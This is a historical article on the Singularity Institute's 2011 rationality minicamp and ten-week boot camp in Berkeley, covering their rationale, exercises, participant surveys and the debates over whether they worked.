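# The Singularity Institute's Rationality Minicamps and Rationality Boot Camp, 2011–2012

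## Why the Singularity Institute started rationality camps

In the summer of 2011 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran two residential courses in practical reasoning: a one-week "minicamp", followed by the ten-week Rationality Boot Camp. The institute ran three more minicamps in 2012, while a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), was being set up to continue the teaching. Most available information about the camps comes from people who ran them, attended them or argued about them online.

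The Singularity Institute worked mainly on the risks of advanced AI, not on teaching. Kahn (2016) wrote in *The Happiness Code*, a New York Times feature, that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a mostly self-taught AI researcher, created the institute in 2000, partly to study the danger that intelligent machines might one day destroy humanity. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The charity evaluator GiveWell, in *Singularity Summit* (2010), described its mission as lowering the risks of creating AI that far surpasses human abilities. The staff hoped that someone would build a "friendly" AI, one with goals good for people, before anyone built an AI without such goals. When Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell interviewed some of them in early 2011, they said a central theoretical puzzle was how a system could keep rewriting its own code while keeping the same overall goal.

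The people Karnofsky interviewed also told him that the institute spent about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Karnofsky published these figures as estimates from a conversation, and Jasen Murray, one of the interviewees, later agreed that the interview was very outdated, so they indicate only the rough scale of the institute's finances.

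The organisers found their students through LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning with close ties to Yudkowsky. Its core text was the Sequences, his long series of essays on how people form beliefs and go wrong. Applicants to the boot camp had to have read some of these essays, and the organisers advised newcomers to the minicamp to read at least twenty.

### The argument for teaching people to think

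In April 2011, Anna Salamon, who had worked at the institute since 2008, announced the minicamp and explained why the institute was paying for it. The institute wanted to reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. In particular, it wanted to improve the odds that an eventual Singularity, the arrival of machine intelligence far beyond our own, would turn out well by humane standards. That required more rational and effective people. Some could train to do the research, some could fund it or other useful work, and some could influence events for the better wherever they ended up. A week in the Bay Area would help such people become more effective and get to know one another.

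The camps had a precedent in the Visiting Fellows Program, which Murray ran. For more than a year, it had brought people to live and work alongside the staff, usually for a few months. The staff told Karnofsky that it cost about $15,000 a month and had almost paid for itself in donations. The fellows worked on decision theory, modelling friendliness in machines, and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. That round of the programme ended in March 2011, and the boot camp was to replace it for the summer.

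Murray's own case for the boot camp went wider than AI. Murray wrote in a LessWrong comment that friendly AI was only a sub-goal: Yudkowsky had founded the institute because he thought building such an AI was the best way to improve the world, and improving the world was still the point. One organisation could not do all the work. The boot camp would find people who cared about the same thing and make them much likelier to work out correctly what needed doing. They would also act as "checks on our sanity", since Murray did not think he and his colleagues were yet sane enough to solve the world's problems reliably. He expected the programme to pay for itself in time. If it muddled the institute's public image, he added, they could turn it into its own organisation. (According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, the founding papers of what became CFAR date from 18 July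 2011, in the middle of the boot camp.)

All of this assumed that a short course can make people noticeably better at thinking, which nobody at the institute had yet established. Salamon wrote that a week was too short to learn rationality or how to prevent existential risks, and claimed only that it could set people on a path. Her colleagues did believe that good general judgement was a real skill. Michael Vassar, the institute's president, was planning a panel of experts to sort out confused academic literatures such as nutrition, partly to demonstrate that the skill exists. Karnofsky accepted a good deal of the institute's argument about AI but was not convinced about its people. He told them that if they had rare insight and general rationality, they ought to be able to turn those into impressive achievements, and he saw few. The staff called that a fair view for an outsider and said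 they were working to prove themselves.

LessWrong readers discussed money more directly. One, a donor, asked whether the institute had a long-term plan for how graduates would lower risk or was just trying things out. Jonathan Graehl replied that people who benefited from the camp would be far more likely to donate for the rest of their lives, even if they never did any research. Another reader was uncomfortable thinking of a course as a way to raise revenue. A reader posting as wilkox liked the camp better as a way to raise money, and compared it to a cancer charity spending $10,000 on a glitzy day in the lab for potential donors, which would be worthwhile if they went on to give an extra $100,000. Asked why the numbers should come out that way, wilkox admitted not knowing and suggested that the institute track participants' donations. I think that was the most useful idea in the exchange,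 because donations are much easier to measure than rationality.

Kahn reported a narrower motive in 2016. She wrote that Yudkowsky had found over the years that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and that Salamon volunteered in 2011 to work out how to overcome this. Salamon told her that such risks are hard to assess because there is so little data to extrapolate from, which also discourages researchers from looking into them. "We were staring at the problem of staring at the problem," she said. Rice's timeline gives the same account, but it quotes Kahn and so adds no independent support. The two motives are broadly compatible but differ in emphasis. In 2011 Salamon and Murray wrote mainly about finding and improving capable people, while Kahn, writing about CFAR five years later, described a remedy for bad reasoning about AI risk.

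### Ten weeks, or one

Murray announced the boot camp on LessWrong on 22 March 2011. His *Rationality Boot Camp* (2011) describes a programme running six days a week from early June to mid-August, with lectures, exercises, meditation and shared meals. He meant the military name "quite literally". He called the camp an experiment and warned that it might not run smoothly. When a freelancer asked about doing some work on the side, Murray answered that the camp would be "definitely all-consuming".

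Many readers were thrilled. The most thorough objection came from a reader called Vaniver, who wanted the project to succeed but doubted that it would. The boot camp was to last ten weeks, as long as the US Army's basic training. Assuming the army's eleven-hour days, Vaniver calculated that Murray would have to fill 660 hours. A standard college course has 42 hours of class time, so the boot camp would get through about a course and a half every week. Drill and exercise can easily fill that much time, but it is harder to see how mental training would. At California's minimum wage, the hours alone came to $5,280 per person. Vaniver advised running a one-week camp first to find problems that could make a longer one fail, then perhaps trying two weeks, which people could take as holiday. Running two short camps would also let the organisers compare different timetables, which they could not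 do by changing the timetable halfway through one long camp.

The 660 hours are Vaniver's extrapolation, as Murray had given no daily timetable. People with jobs objected to the ten-week length, whatever the daily hours. A married engineer wanted to come but wrote that there was no way to get ten weeks off. Another reader could manage three to five weeks of leave. SilasBarta, who applied anyway, argued that the length would also fill the camp with applicants who had never held a job that paid them to think, and so deprive the organisers of an outside check on their own selection. The Visiting Fellows Program had raised a similar concern. A LessWrong user who knew the program passed on a friend's remark that the fellows had not seemed very practical or results-oriented, and guessed that this was because so many of them were unemployed. Another reader, wedrifid, put the chance that SilasBarta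 would be the only participant who had held such a job at under 5%. The institute accepted wedrifid and rejected SilasBarta.

On 24 April Salamon announced the minicamp. It came about largely by luck, though it resembles the trial run that Vaniver had asked for. Salamon explained that the house the institute had rented for the boot camp turned out to come with a free week at the start, and the staff decided to use it because readers had been asking for something shorter. By then the deadline for the boot camp had passed, and the minicamp would end only days before the boot camp began, which left little time to learn from it.

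The terms of entry were as follows.

| | Boot camp | Minicamp |
|---|---|---|
| Planned dates | First week of June to mid-August | 28 May to 4 June |
| Free to participants | Tuition, room, board and airfare | Tuition, board and a bed in a shared room; flights for a few |
| Reading | Some of the Sequences, plus any posts the organisers assigned | At least twenty posts from the core Sequences, as advice |
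| Selection | Written application, then a Skype interview | Short form, then an interview |
| Deadline | Midnight on Friday 8 April | Thursday 28 April, or the next day at the latest |
| Places | 10 | "Just over 20" |

The boot camp form was more demanding than the minicamp form. Applicants had to list their accomplishments and their top three ideas for projects to make the world better, and Murray wanted people who had shown high productivity and already seemed good at forming accurate beliefs. Several readers found this daunting, and one described repeatedly opening and closing the form. Salamon said the minicamp form could take as little as ten minutes, and she urged people to apply even if the boot camp had rejected them. She also allowed partial visits.

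By 28 April, four days after the announcement, Salamon had 91 applications. The final count was 112 for "just over 20" places. The short format had plainly reached people whom the long one had not, but older readers asked for something like six months' notice, and readers overseas needed time to find affordable flights. Salamon agreed that many of the people she most wanted had to plan ahead, and said she would try to give more warning in future.

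### "Without it sounding like a cult"

A free residential course with a military name, run by people with unusual beliefs about the future, was bound to make some people nervous. In the comments on *Rationality Boot Camp*, a reader called AdeleneDawner asked how far the organisers would tolerate people opting out of particular exercises. AdeleneDawner had a firm policy of not feeling obliged to do anything they hadn't specifically agreed to, and wondered whether this would be grounds for being sent home. Another reader said that a boot camp is designed to be immersive, with "unfortunately cultic effects", and that many people care a great deal about fine-grained consent. A third had joked that the seminar on Scientology's Xenu and thetans would be mandatory. Other readers voted the joke down and its author deleted it, then explained that they had meant it to make the same point.

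Murray called AdeleneDawner's question a good one and admitted that he had not quite figured out the answer. One possibility, he wrote, was to give everyone under serious consideration as much concrete information about the activities as he could, and to allow each person a fixed number of "outs", each for skipping one activity. The information would go some way towards informed consent. The outs are a weaker safeguard, because a fixed number implies that someone who has used them all must take part in whatever comes next, which is the kind of open-ended obligation AdeleneDawner refused to accept.

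Other readers were less troubled. One pointed out that people use "boot camp" for any intensive course. Another said they would refuse to do anything insane or unethical whether or not the rules allowed them to refuse, and trusted the people involved enough to doubt that it would come up. Someone replied that things that are fine for most people can be too much for a particular person, and asked how the staff would recognise overload. AdeleneDawner, who had noticed and left cult-like situations before, was not worried about cults.

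The subject came up again in April, when a young reader wanted to attend the minicamp and needed a way to describe it to their parents "without it sounding like a cult". Readers suggested "summer program at an AI think-tank" and "interning at an AI research institution". One had told their own parents that it was a cult, then explained further when they stared. Another advised describing it honestly, but perhaps leaving out existential risk if the parents knew too little about the subject to follow. The replies were good-humoured and mostly about presentation. None of the readers discussed the more serious worry that living among people with strong shared goals can change a person's own goals.

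A participant in a separate LessWrong discussion had spent about a week at the institute's house for a decision theory workshop. They noticed obvious shifts in their own values, just from being around more altruistic people and talking with them. Most of the effect wore off after they left.

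## The one-week minicamp of May and June 2011

The minicamp ran from 28 May to 4 June 2011 in the institute's rented house in Berkeley. Salamon organised it with Luke Muehlhauser, a visiting fellow who wrote long, heavily referenced LessWrong posts on psychology and ethics. She announced herself, Muehlhauser and Divia Melwani as the instructors, but others also taught. Andrew Critch, a mathematics graduate student, took part and led a few sessions. Will Ryan led one on physical contact. Yudkowsky visited, but said he had done little beyond acting as a sounding board. Brandon Reinhart, a participant, got the impression that Yudkowsky was somewhat sceptical of the whole thing.

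Salamon's *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011) describes a plan for two three-hour classes a day, with shared meals, soccer, poker, karaoke and trips around the Bay Area. Eight classes were to be on rationality, five on social effectiveness and three on existential risk, for a total of 48 hours. Participants could also book individual meetings about careers or about starting a LessWrong group at home. Salamon planned to split the class in two for probability and AI risk, because beginners' questions might bore everyone else, and to let people choose their half. She was still working out the details at the time of writing, and the instructors changed the programme as they went along.

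### What they practised

Some of the rationality classes taught ways to get a usable answer from poor information. In a Fermi calculation, for example, a person breaks an unknown quantity into factors, roughly guesses each one, and multiplies the guesses. One participant later used such calculations to decide to graduate early.

The minicamp also covered Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far evidence should move a belief. You multiply the odds you gave the belief beforehand by how probable the evidence is if the belief is true, divided by how probable it is if the belief is false. Salamon had a version without arithmetic, the "Litany for Simplified Bayes", which consists of three questions: what you would expect to see if a belief were true, what you would expect to see if it were false, and what you actually see. The litany leaves out the starting odds, but it makes people consider what they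 would see if they were wrong. Reinhart put the litany into a guide for new employees at Valve Software, the games company where he worked.

When readers of *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* (2012), the announcement of the following year's camps, asked for a specific exercise, Yudkowsky named "value of information" and said many people had liked it. The value of a piece of information is how much better off you can expect to be by learning it before you decide. It is worth getting if that benefit outweighs the money and effort required. Participants learned the calculation and then practised noticing how much a thing costs, how long it lasts and how often it happens.

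Here is an invented example, not one from the camp. A commuter wonders whether a different route to work would be quicker. Trying it would cost her 10 minutes, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that it would save 3 minutes on each of her next 400 trips. If it turns out to be no better, she goes back to the old route and has lost only the 10 minutes. The trial is therefore worth

0.2 × 3 × 400 − 10 = 230 minutes,

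or nearly four hours, even though it will probably fail. If she were moving house after ten more trips, the expected saving would be only 6 minutes and she shouldn't bother. She needs at least 17 trips to come out ahead. The 400 does most of the work here, and it is easy to overlook when the likeliest result is a wasted ten minutes.

Guy Srinivasan, another participant, took a similar lesson from the instructors' repeated advice to try things. He thought he had spent far too much time on what he already knew and too little on exploring.

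Critch taught a session on changing one's own likes and dislikes. Reinhart, who had just started learning the guitar, used it to make practice more enjoyable. He listened to music he liked beforehand, put favourite objects around where he played, and had a beer after three hours. Almost a year later he had practised for 415 hours, much of it in time he would once have spent on *World of Warcraft*. In a session on productivity and scholarship, Muehlhauser advised people entering a new field to begin with review articles and Wikipedia, to learn the vocabulary before reading anything difficult. One participant praised this session in the comments on *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI* (2011), Yudkowsky's appeal for money to hire Muehlhauser, whose LessWrong username was lukeprog. The participant added that regular readers would find little in the session surprising, because Muehlhauser had already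 posted on these subjects.

Muehlhauser's five three-hour sessions on social skills made up almost a third of the planned teaching. He covered body language, dress and social courage, and planned trips to clothing shops. For people who already had the basics, he offered more advanced lessons in business skills. He promised not to repeat the popular claim that words carry 7% of a message, tone of voice 38% and body language 55%, which comes from a misreading of two 1967 studies. One participant found their usual style on Muehlhauser's list of things not to wear.

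Several people found the social lessons the easiest to apply. One participant, who posted a mixed review in 2012, had begun to get compliments, and smiles from strangers in the street. The rationality sessions had also seemed right, but a year later the reviewer was still working out how to turn them into good decisions. The reviewer thought that anyone who wanted only the social training might do better elsewhere, but also said that other participants had reported spectacular gains.

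### Who came, and what they heard about AI

Salamon later said that 25 people were admitted. Besides Reinhart, Srinivasan and Critch, those who wrote about the week under their own names include Matt Elder, Ben Hoffman, Michael Curzi and David Jones, who posted as TheDave. One participant flew in from Europe. Another regretted that there were so many students and blamed the short notice. A 21-year-old, among the youngest there, found the group more professionally successful than the people at the LessWrong meetups they had been to. The participant said Muehlhauser had told them that the organisers had looked for fairly extroverted people.

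Reinhart gave the fullest account of what the participants believed. Some had read LessWrong for years, while several were curious newcomers who had found it through things like *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction. Very few were strongly committed to working on existential risk, and many strongly doubted that it was a serious problem. Reinhart watched for sessions that felt like "cheering for the team" and saw none. He did notice that interest in cryonics (freezing bodies after death in the hope of reviving them later) was more common than in a random group.

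Nine of the 48 planned hours were for existential risk, and AI was only part of that. Reinhart wrote that the participants discussed the subject but that the institute "almost went too light" on it. The reviewer with mixed opinions remembered only sessions on rationality and on social effectiveness. Both were writing almost a year later, and neither had counted hours, but they agree that AI was a small part of the week.

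The camp could still win people over to the institute without teaching much about AI. Reinhart arrived sceptical, thinking the institute might be "a little religion-like". He left much more confident that it did good and that the right people were leading it, and he attributed the second change to meeting them. The institute's staff wrote in 2012 that the minicamp had paid for itself through later donations from participants, who plausibly would not have given nearly as much otherwise. Before the camp, wilkox had suggested tracking this outcome, but the staff gave no figures.

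### The last-day survey

On the final day the participants filled in an anonymous survey. The organisers asked them to be honest and explained that accurate answers would help more than positive ones. Salamon published these results, here in order of the mean score:

| Question, answered from 0 to 10 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Are you glad you came? | 10 | 9.3 |
| Did you like spending time with the other participants? | 9 | 8.8 |
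| Did you like Muehlhauser's sessions? | 9 | 8.7 |
| Are you more motivated to modify your emotions and dispositions? | 9 | 8.3 |
| Are you more motivated to learn epistemic rationality? | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Are you more motivated to gain social skills? | 8 | 7.7 |
| Have you gained social skills? | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Will your life go significantly differently? | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Has your epistemic rationality improved? | 7 | 6.9 |
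| Have you become more skilled at modifying your emotions and dispositions? | 7 | 6.3 |

Epistemic rationality here means skill at forming accurate beliefs. Participants gave the highest scores to how much they had enjoyed the week, somewhat lower ones to how motivated they now felt, and the lowest to what had changed. This fits Salamon's earlier claim that a week could only set people on a path. She was most pleasantly surprised by the answers about whether life would go differently.

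Her own litany shows how little the survey can establish, since participants would probably have given the camp high marks whether it had made them better thinkers or had only been a very good week among likeable people. In 2012 a reader objected that ratings out of ten come out around 7 for almost anything. If that is right, the scores for improvement are about what any course would get. Yudkowsky replied that the staff had noticed a similar problem in the weekly practice sessions they were by then running, where ratings from 1 to 5 stayed much the same however much people seemed to enjoy themselves.

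The organisers also asked for testimonials that they could show to other people. Elder wrote, "I'm now a more powerful person than I was a week ago". Hoffman said it was now normal and easy for him to try things out and test his beliefs. Jones felt that the camp had broken "common sense" down into separate skills that he could work on one at a time.

Critch later said he had gone from about five hours of research a day to ten and had kept this up for months, but he warned that his experience might not be typical because he had taught some of the sessions. Srinivasan estimated soon after the camp that changes he had made were worth seven extra hours a week and $5,000 a year, but added that any week-long self-improvement retreat might have had a similar effect. He explained in 2012 that most of the gain came from playing fewer games and buying a car. He had found these changes by writing down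 how he spent the 168 hours of a week and examining the biggest items, which anyone could do at home in a couple of hours.

SilasBarta, whom the institute had turned down for the boot camp, asked in 2012 for evidence that a Christian retreat could not produce just as easily. One participant listed several improvements in reply, then conceded that someone back from such a retreat would give "the same report in different words". But Jones bet that the effects on him of another inspirational retreat would not have lasted nearly a year. His reason was that the minicamp's instructors had taught skills and let the inspiration come from finding that the skills worked.

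### Complaints

The 2012 announcement drew so much praise from past participants that some readers grew suspicious and asked for the negatives. Salamon then posted the answers to a survey question about what had not worked.

Srinivasan, who had enjoyed the week, wrote the most useful criticism. He found the camp increasingly disorganised towards the end, and he thought this was because the instructors believed they had found something better than their original plan. Several exercises felt artificial to him. One had participants argue for a fixed answer to show them what rationalising feels like, but to him it felt like playing a game. There was also too much to learn and not enough time to practise it. Reinhart agreed that the camp was disorganised, but credited the instructors for being willing to change course. He too got most of the value from the early sessions, because he couldn't absorb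 many more techniques until he had used the first ones.

Srinivasan's last complaint was that he had begun to trust people at the camp too easily. He came unsettlingly close to accepting another participant's investment advice without looking for evidence against it. He had also assumed that meditation was mystical nonsense, but then people he had watched reason carefully for days told him it was well worth investigating. He felt he had to take them seriously, and also that their opinion swayed him more than it should have. The hazard he described is real in a course like this one, because people who have been right about several things in a row are persuasive about the next one, whether or not they know anything about it. Reinhart was less impressed by meditation and was content to let other people test it.

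The participant from Europe complained instead that the instructors, because they lived among people who shared their outlook, had said too little about getting things done among people who don't, which sometimes means keeping quiet when your boss is wrong.

### "Wildly successful"

SilasBarta asked what grounds the institute had for describing the minicamp as "wildly successful". He raised the question under an institute post about the camp and in the institute's summer fundraising thread, where it was the top comment for a long time. He asked again in August 2011 under Yudkowsky's appeal for money to hire Muehlhauser, since the camp was part of the case for hiring him.

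Muehlhauser replied that the staff had collected a lot of data before and during the camp and were waiting to collect more because people's lives take time to change. He wrote that by all qualitative measures the camp seemed to have been a success. SilasBarta asked how it could be too early for evidence of success but not too early to call the camp a success. Muehlhauser answered that he had evidence in the Bayesian sense, though not in the scientific sense. The distinction is fair, since anything more likely if the camp worked than if it didn't is some evidence that it worked. But such evidence can be weak, and the word "wildly" suggests that it was strong. When another reader asked for the raw data, Muehlhauser had already said that publishing more would take staff time the institute did not have.

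Salamon then posted the survey scores and explained that she had meant the camp was "more like a successful party or conference", in that nearly everyone was extremely glad they had come and the sessions had influenced what people did for at least the next few weeks. She did not mean that it had definitely created a new kind of super-rational person, which she said "would be a weird call from this data". The scores support her narrower claim. But donors who read that a rationality course was wildly successful would naturally think it had made people more rational, and Salamon offered her definition only after they had pressed the institute for evidence.

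The most serious doubt in the thread came from a reader called Konkvistador, who feared that participants had mistaken being among impressive people for becoming impressive themselves, and that the feeling would fade once they left the group. A former visiting fellow had also ended their stay feeling that it would change their life. Most of the effects faded within months, though several factors combined to make them permanently somewhat happier. They acknowledged that the newer teaching might work better. A participant replied to Konkvistador with a list of concrete gains, including more than $1,000 saved that summer by negotiating, but had also stayed in California after the camp and learned a lot from the people around the institute.

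### The promised comparison

To answer these doubts, the institute planned to compare the participants with a second group. Before the camp's effects could show, both groups had completed a long anonymous survey about their income, happiness, anxiety, friendships and relationships. Salamon intended to repeat it a year after the camp to see whether the participants had improved more. Muehlhauser planned a smaller test of his lessons on dress. He was collecting photographs of participants from before and after the camp, and meant to ask strangers which look they preferred without telling them which was which. This test would not have relied on the participants' own opinions.

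The second group consisted of applicants who had passed the institute's first screening but not its last. A reader objected that one week of training probably affects someone's next year less than their own abilities and circumstances do. If the participants did better, it would most likely be because the institute had picked people who were going to do better anyway.

Salamon accepted that the groups differed. She said the staff had discussed admitting people at random, but for a first attempt they preferred to take the 25 they most wanted and try randomising later if the camp went well (they did so in 2012). She also argued that they had not selected people for their potential to improve. Younger applicants were less likely to get in because they had fewer accomplishments, though they probably had more room to grow. This could make the comparison understate the camp's effect, but nobody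 could know how far the two biases would cancel out.

Her best answer was that the staff had marked which rejected applicants came closest to getting in, who were presumably much like the participants who were barely admitted. If these near misses later did about as well as the participants, selection probably explained the difference between participants and rejected applicants. If they did about as well as the other rejected applicants, more of the difference was due to the camp. The idea is sound, but with only 25 participants and a handful of near misses, chance could easily have obscured any real effect.

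In spring 2012, nearly a year after the minicamp, Yudkowsky told LessWrong that a participant had volunteered to run the follow-up and that it was under way. He then corrected himself, saying that the volunteer was following up the boot camp and that the minicamp follow-up would have to wait until the institute had hired an executive assistant. One participant had kept in touch with almost all the others by Skype and reported dramatic benefits for some, noticeable benefits for nearly everyone and no harm to anybody. This was one enthusiast's impression, without a comparison group. Salamon still spoke of an "upcoming re-survey", but neither the 2011 nor the 2012 discussion contains any results from it or any sign that the institute completed the comparison.

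## The ten-week boot camp of summer 2011

Murray announced the boot camp and chose its participants, but people who had just finished the minicamp did much of the teaching. Salamon taught the classes on rationality, Muehlhauser taught social skills, Critch gave a session on changing one's own desires, and Murray taught meditation.

Sources differ on when the boot camp began. Murray's announcement, *Rationality Boot Camp*, gave the first week of June, while Issa Rice's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* gives mid-June. The best evidence is John Faben's *The first four days* (2011), a participant's blog post dated Sunday 12 June, which describes classes on the previous Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. That puts the first class on 8 June, four days after the minicamp ended. Rice probably inferred mid-June from the dates of the posts the timeline cites. The length is less certain, because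 Yudkowsky called it a nine-week camp in his appeal of 24 August, *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI*. Nine weeks from 8 June is 10 August and ten weeks is 17 August, so either could fit the mid-August finish Murray had planned.

### What Murray planned

Murray wanted to fill the time with practice, so participants were to finish any reading before they arrived. Some of the skills he listed were clearly about reasoning, such as betting at the right odds and taking account of what other people know. He also wanted to teach focus, non-attachment and social courage, through meditation and an exercise called rejection therapy. Drawing lessons were meant to train people to see details they had overlooked and show them that they could learn something that had looked like a "mysterious superpower". Most of the drawing exercises were to come from Betty Edwards's *Drawing on the Right Side of the Brain*.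 One reader, who had never learned to draw before the age of 28, was working through the book and said it felt like using a cheat code. Another thought its theory about the two halves of the brain was debunked but its exercises were good.

The most ambitious promise was to run A/B tests on the participants and so "begin the tradition of evidence-based rationality training". In an A/B test, half the group does one version of an exercise, half does another, and the organisers compare the results. The camp had ten places, so each group would have five people. With groups that small, a test can reliably detect only a difference of about two standard deviations or more. At two standard deviations, the average person taught one way does better than 98% of people taught the other way. A reader asked how the staff would manage the tests with so few students.

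Another reader, drawing on training in education, raised the harder problem of what the tests would measure. Under the No Child Left Behind law, American schools had been judged for years by standardised tests that measured whether pupils could solve tidy problems, but not whether they could recognise that a messy situation called for mathematics. Someone could likewise pass many rationality tests and still lack whatever the institute cared about. The reader asked how the institute had guarded against this, but got no answer in the thread.

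| Murray's plan | What is on record |
|---|---|
| Training six days a week | Two or three classes a day on the first Wednesday, Thursday and Friday |
| Meditation | Half an hour a day, planned for the whole camp |
| Rejection therapy | A session on the second day |
| Drawing | On the timetable for a later week |
| New games every few days | Three games in the first three days |
| A/B tests | No mention of any |
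| Burning Man, the desert festival, for those who wanted to go | No mention of the trip |
| A detailed curriculum and postmortem, mostly or wholly public | No public copy has turned up |

The blanks don't prove that the staff dropped these plans, especially for the last weeks, since we know much less about them than about the first.

### The first three days of classes

Faben wrote from memory on the Sunday and warned that he had probably tidied events into a better story. The camp opened with a talk by Murray on meditation, which lasted about an hour, followed by five exercises. Participants attended to the feeling of their breath for five minutes, then to whether each breath was going in or out. Next they noted sensations in the body and sorted them into pleasant and unpleasant. They then did much the same with their thoughts, and finally with their emotions. Faben found the bodily sensations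 easiest and the last two exercises by far the hardest. He noticed that he put his thoughts into words much more when he tried to note them.

The next class was on nonviolent communication, a method in which people say what they observe and feel instead of passing judgement. The class practised telling observations, such as "You came twenty minutes late", from evaluations, such as "you are unreliable". It set off Faben's "woo detector", because the presenter made strong claims for the method and, according to Wikipedia, few published studies supported it. A shortage of studies is a reason not to be very sure that a method works, though it doesn't show that the method fails. By Sunday Faben had not noticed anyone in the house mentioning its principles. A whole week on the method was still scheduled, and he planned to reconsider it then.

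On Thursday, participants did rejection therapy, in which they made requests they expected people to refuse, to become less afraid of refusal. Faben seemed an ideal candidate. He often went without things he wanted from shops to avoid bothering the shopkeeper, and had recently been unable to ask a pharmacist about mosquito bites. Yet he had very little trouble asking strangers to swap T-shirts with him, or asking for free ice cream in at least three ice cream shops. He thought the exercise was fun but found it hard to believe it was useful, though he acknowledged that he might be unusual. His experience suggests a real weakness in the exercise, since if knowing that it is a game takes the fear away, it may do little to make ordinary requests easier.

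Others got more from rejection therapy. The minicamp participant who saved more than $1,000 by negotiating wrote in the comments on *Help Fund Lukeprog at SIAI* that it had multiplied their confidence, and credited it with both the negotiating and a rise in income. A reader of Murray's announcement who had tried similar exercises advised asking only for things you actually want, because people say yes surprisingly often. This reader had learned that they were wrong about what other people would mind. Done that way, the exercise corrects a false belief as well as making people less nervous, which makes it a better fit for a rationality course.

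Several participants went round Berkeley asking strangers for money. Faben disliked this because he didn't want other people asking him for money. A reader had made much the same objection in March, saying that the exercise involves strangers and would be obnoxious if a lot of people did it.

### Games with trivia cards

Salamon's first rationality class used cards from *Wits & Wagers*, a quiz game whose questions have numerical answers that hardly anyone knows. In the updating game, everyone privately guesses the answer to a question. They then share their guesses and reasons, guess again, and check the answer. The purpose is to learn what it feels like to change an estimate because of what other people know.

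One question Faben remembered was what year a woman first orbited the Earth. Suppose that four players guess 1975, 1963, 1965 and 1970. The first player hears the other three guesses, which average 1966, and changes hers to 1972, a third of the way to that average. If all four players know equally little and make independent errors, her best second guess is the average of all four numbers, about 1968, so she should have moved three-quarters of the way. A good reason can justify moving further. If one player clearly remembers that Valentina Tereshkova flew in 1963, the others should all move to 1963, which is the right answer.

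A written list of first guesses, second guesses and answers over thirty or forty questions would show whether a player regularly updates too little or too much, which is hard to tell from a single question. Faben felt that he had updated too little and had the impression that others had updated too much. He couldn't check, because the group kept no proper records, which he thought was probably a mistake. He also noticed that some of the updating happened because the game called for it. The camp had promised to measure its own exercises, so the lack of records was a missed opportunity, as the game produces a score without extra work.

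The second game was about rationalisation, which means defending a belief you already hold instead of asking whether it is true. In pairs, players each made a guess and then argued for it as heatedly as they could, to learn what rationalising feels like. Faben and his partner Thomas found this impossible because neither could pretend to care about an answer they could look up on Wikipedia in seconds. Srinivasan had found a similar exercise at the minicamp just as artificial. But Faben thought he had since caught himself rationalising on other subjects, so just hearing the idea explained may have helped.

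Salamon explained in a comment on *The first four days* that the exercise was really called the "Changing course mid-stream game". It was meant to show players what rationalisation feels like, but also to have them practise changing their minds after arguing for a position and notice what curiosity feels like when they try to work out the right answer. Faben describes only the heated argument. He apparently missed the change of course, which sounds like the more valuable half.

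Friday's rationality class worked better for Faben. Participants made statements and gave their reasons for believing them, meaning whatever had actually led them to the belief. The exercise distinguished these reasons from justifications, which are arguments that a belief is true and may occur to you only when someone asks. Faben's example was his belief that he was typing in Arial. He believed it because he had seen similar letters before and heard people call them Arial, and because he remembered disliking the previous font and changing it. A reader suggested that pointing to the font menu would be a justification if you hadn't looked at it until someone questioned you. The distinction matters because a belief ought to weaken when its real reasons turn out to be bad, but you can lose a justification and go on believing as before. Faben found the exercise illuminating, though he noted that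 it is harder with contentious or deeply held beliefs.

The same class practised being specific by listing five examples of each of several categories, from colours to "times you were surprised". Faben thought having concrete examples in mind was a useful skill but doubted that half an hour of this game had developed it. He couldn't tell, because he didn't know how good he had been beforehand.

On the third day, Muehlhauser began his class on body language with a staring exercise from Scientology. Participants tried to look into someone's eyes for fifteen minutes. Faben looked away five times, remembered warnings he had read on LessWrong about the Scientology stare, and did not see why the skill was useful. Muehlhauser replied under the post that people who are comfortable with strong eye contact can use it when it helps them, for example when listening or when talking to people of high status.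 This is a reasonable case for learning to hold eye contact, though it doesn't clearly explain why the exercise needed to last fifteen minutes.

Critch ended the day by teaching much the same subject as he had at the minicamp. Faben admitted that he had either not paid attention or not understood. He still found the methods plausible, partly because Critch seemed "quite a normal guy" and was enthusiastic about them.

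### Trying a skill and judging it

Faben doubted the curriculum, but he insisted that he was enjoying himself. He was living with ten other bright, interesting people and expected the camp as a whole to be awesome.

Salamon welcomed Faben's criticism but thought he was making it at the wrong moment. She suggested that he first look for ways to master a skill, then discuss in a separate part of the post whether it was worth having. She had found that wondering whether a course was silly made it much harder to change how she thought, because such change takes concentration and a willingness to feel foolish for a while. She compared this to suspending disbelief at a film. Another commenter warned Faben about the nocebo effect, in which expecting something not to help makes it less likely to help. A third said that you can take an exercise seriously without believing that it works, and that they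 studied mathematics this way, without much enjoyment and usually with no specific idea of how it would help their research.

Salamon's advice is good for a student, but it fits less well with the camp's other purpose. In the same comment, she wrote that the institute was running the camp "mostly to learn how to run such programs". People who put off judging an exercise need a better record than memory, and nobody had written down the results of the updating game, at least. Salamon also wrote that if the camp worked, it would work through participants who actively shaped it to help themselves learn. That may well be true of any course, but it makes a failure hard to interpret, since a participant who learns nothing can always conclude that they didn't try properly.

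### Talking to elephants

According to the timetable Faben had seen, the following weeks would cover cognitive behavioural therapy, more nonviolent communication and Internal Family Systems, then drawing, then more social skills. Faben approved of cognitive behavioural therapy, which he called the only talking therapy proven to work. He was less reassured by what he read about Internal Family Systems on Wikipedia.

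Internal Family Systems is a form of psychotherapy that treats a person's mind as a group of "parts" with different aims. Lincoln Quirk, another participant, described on the camp's blog how the group learned it. He complained that the name was another "bullshit acronym" and had nothing to do with families. He explained the method with the familiar image of the mind as a rider on an elephant, where the rider is conscious reasoning and the elephant is habit and emotion. In Internal Family Systems, there are several elephants pulling in different directions.

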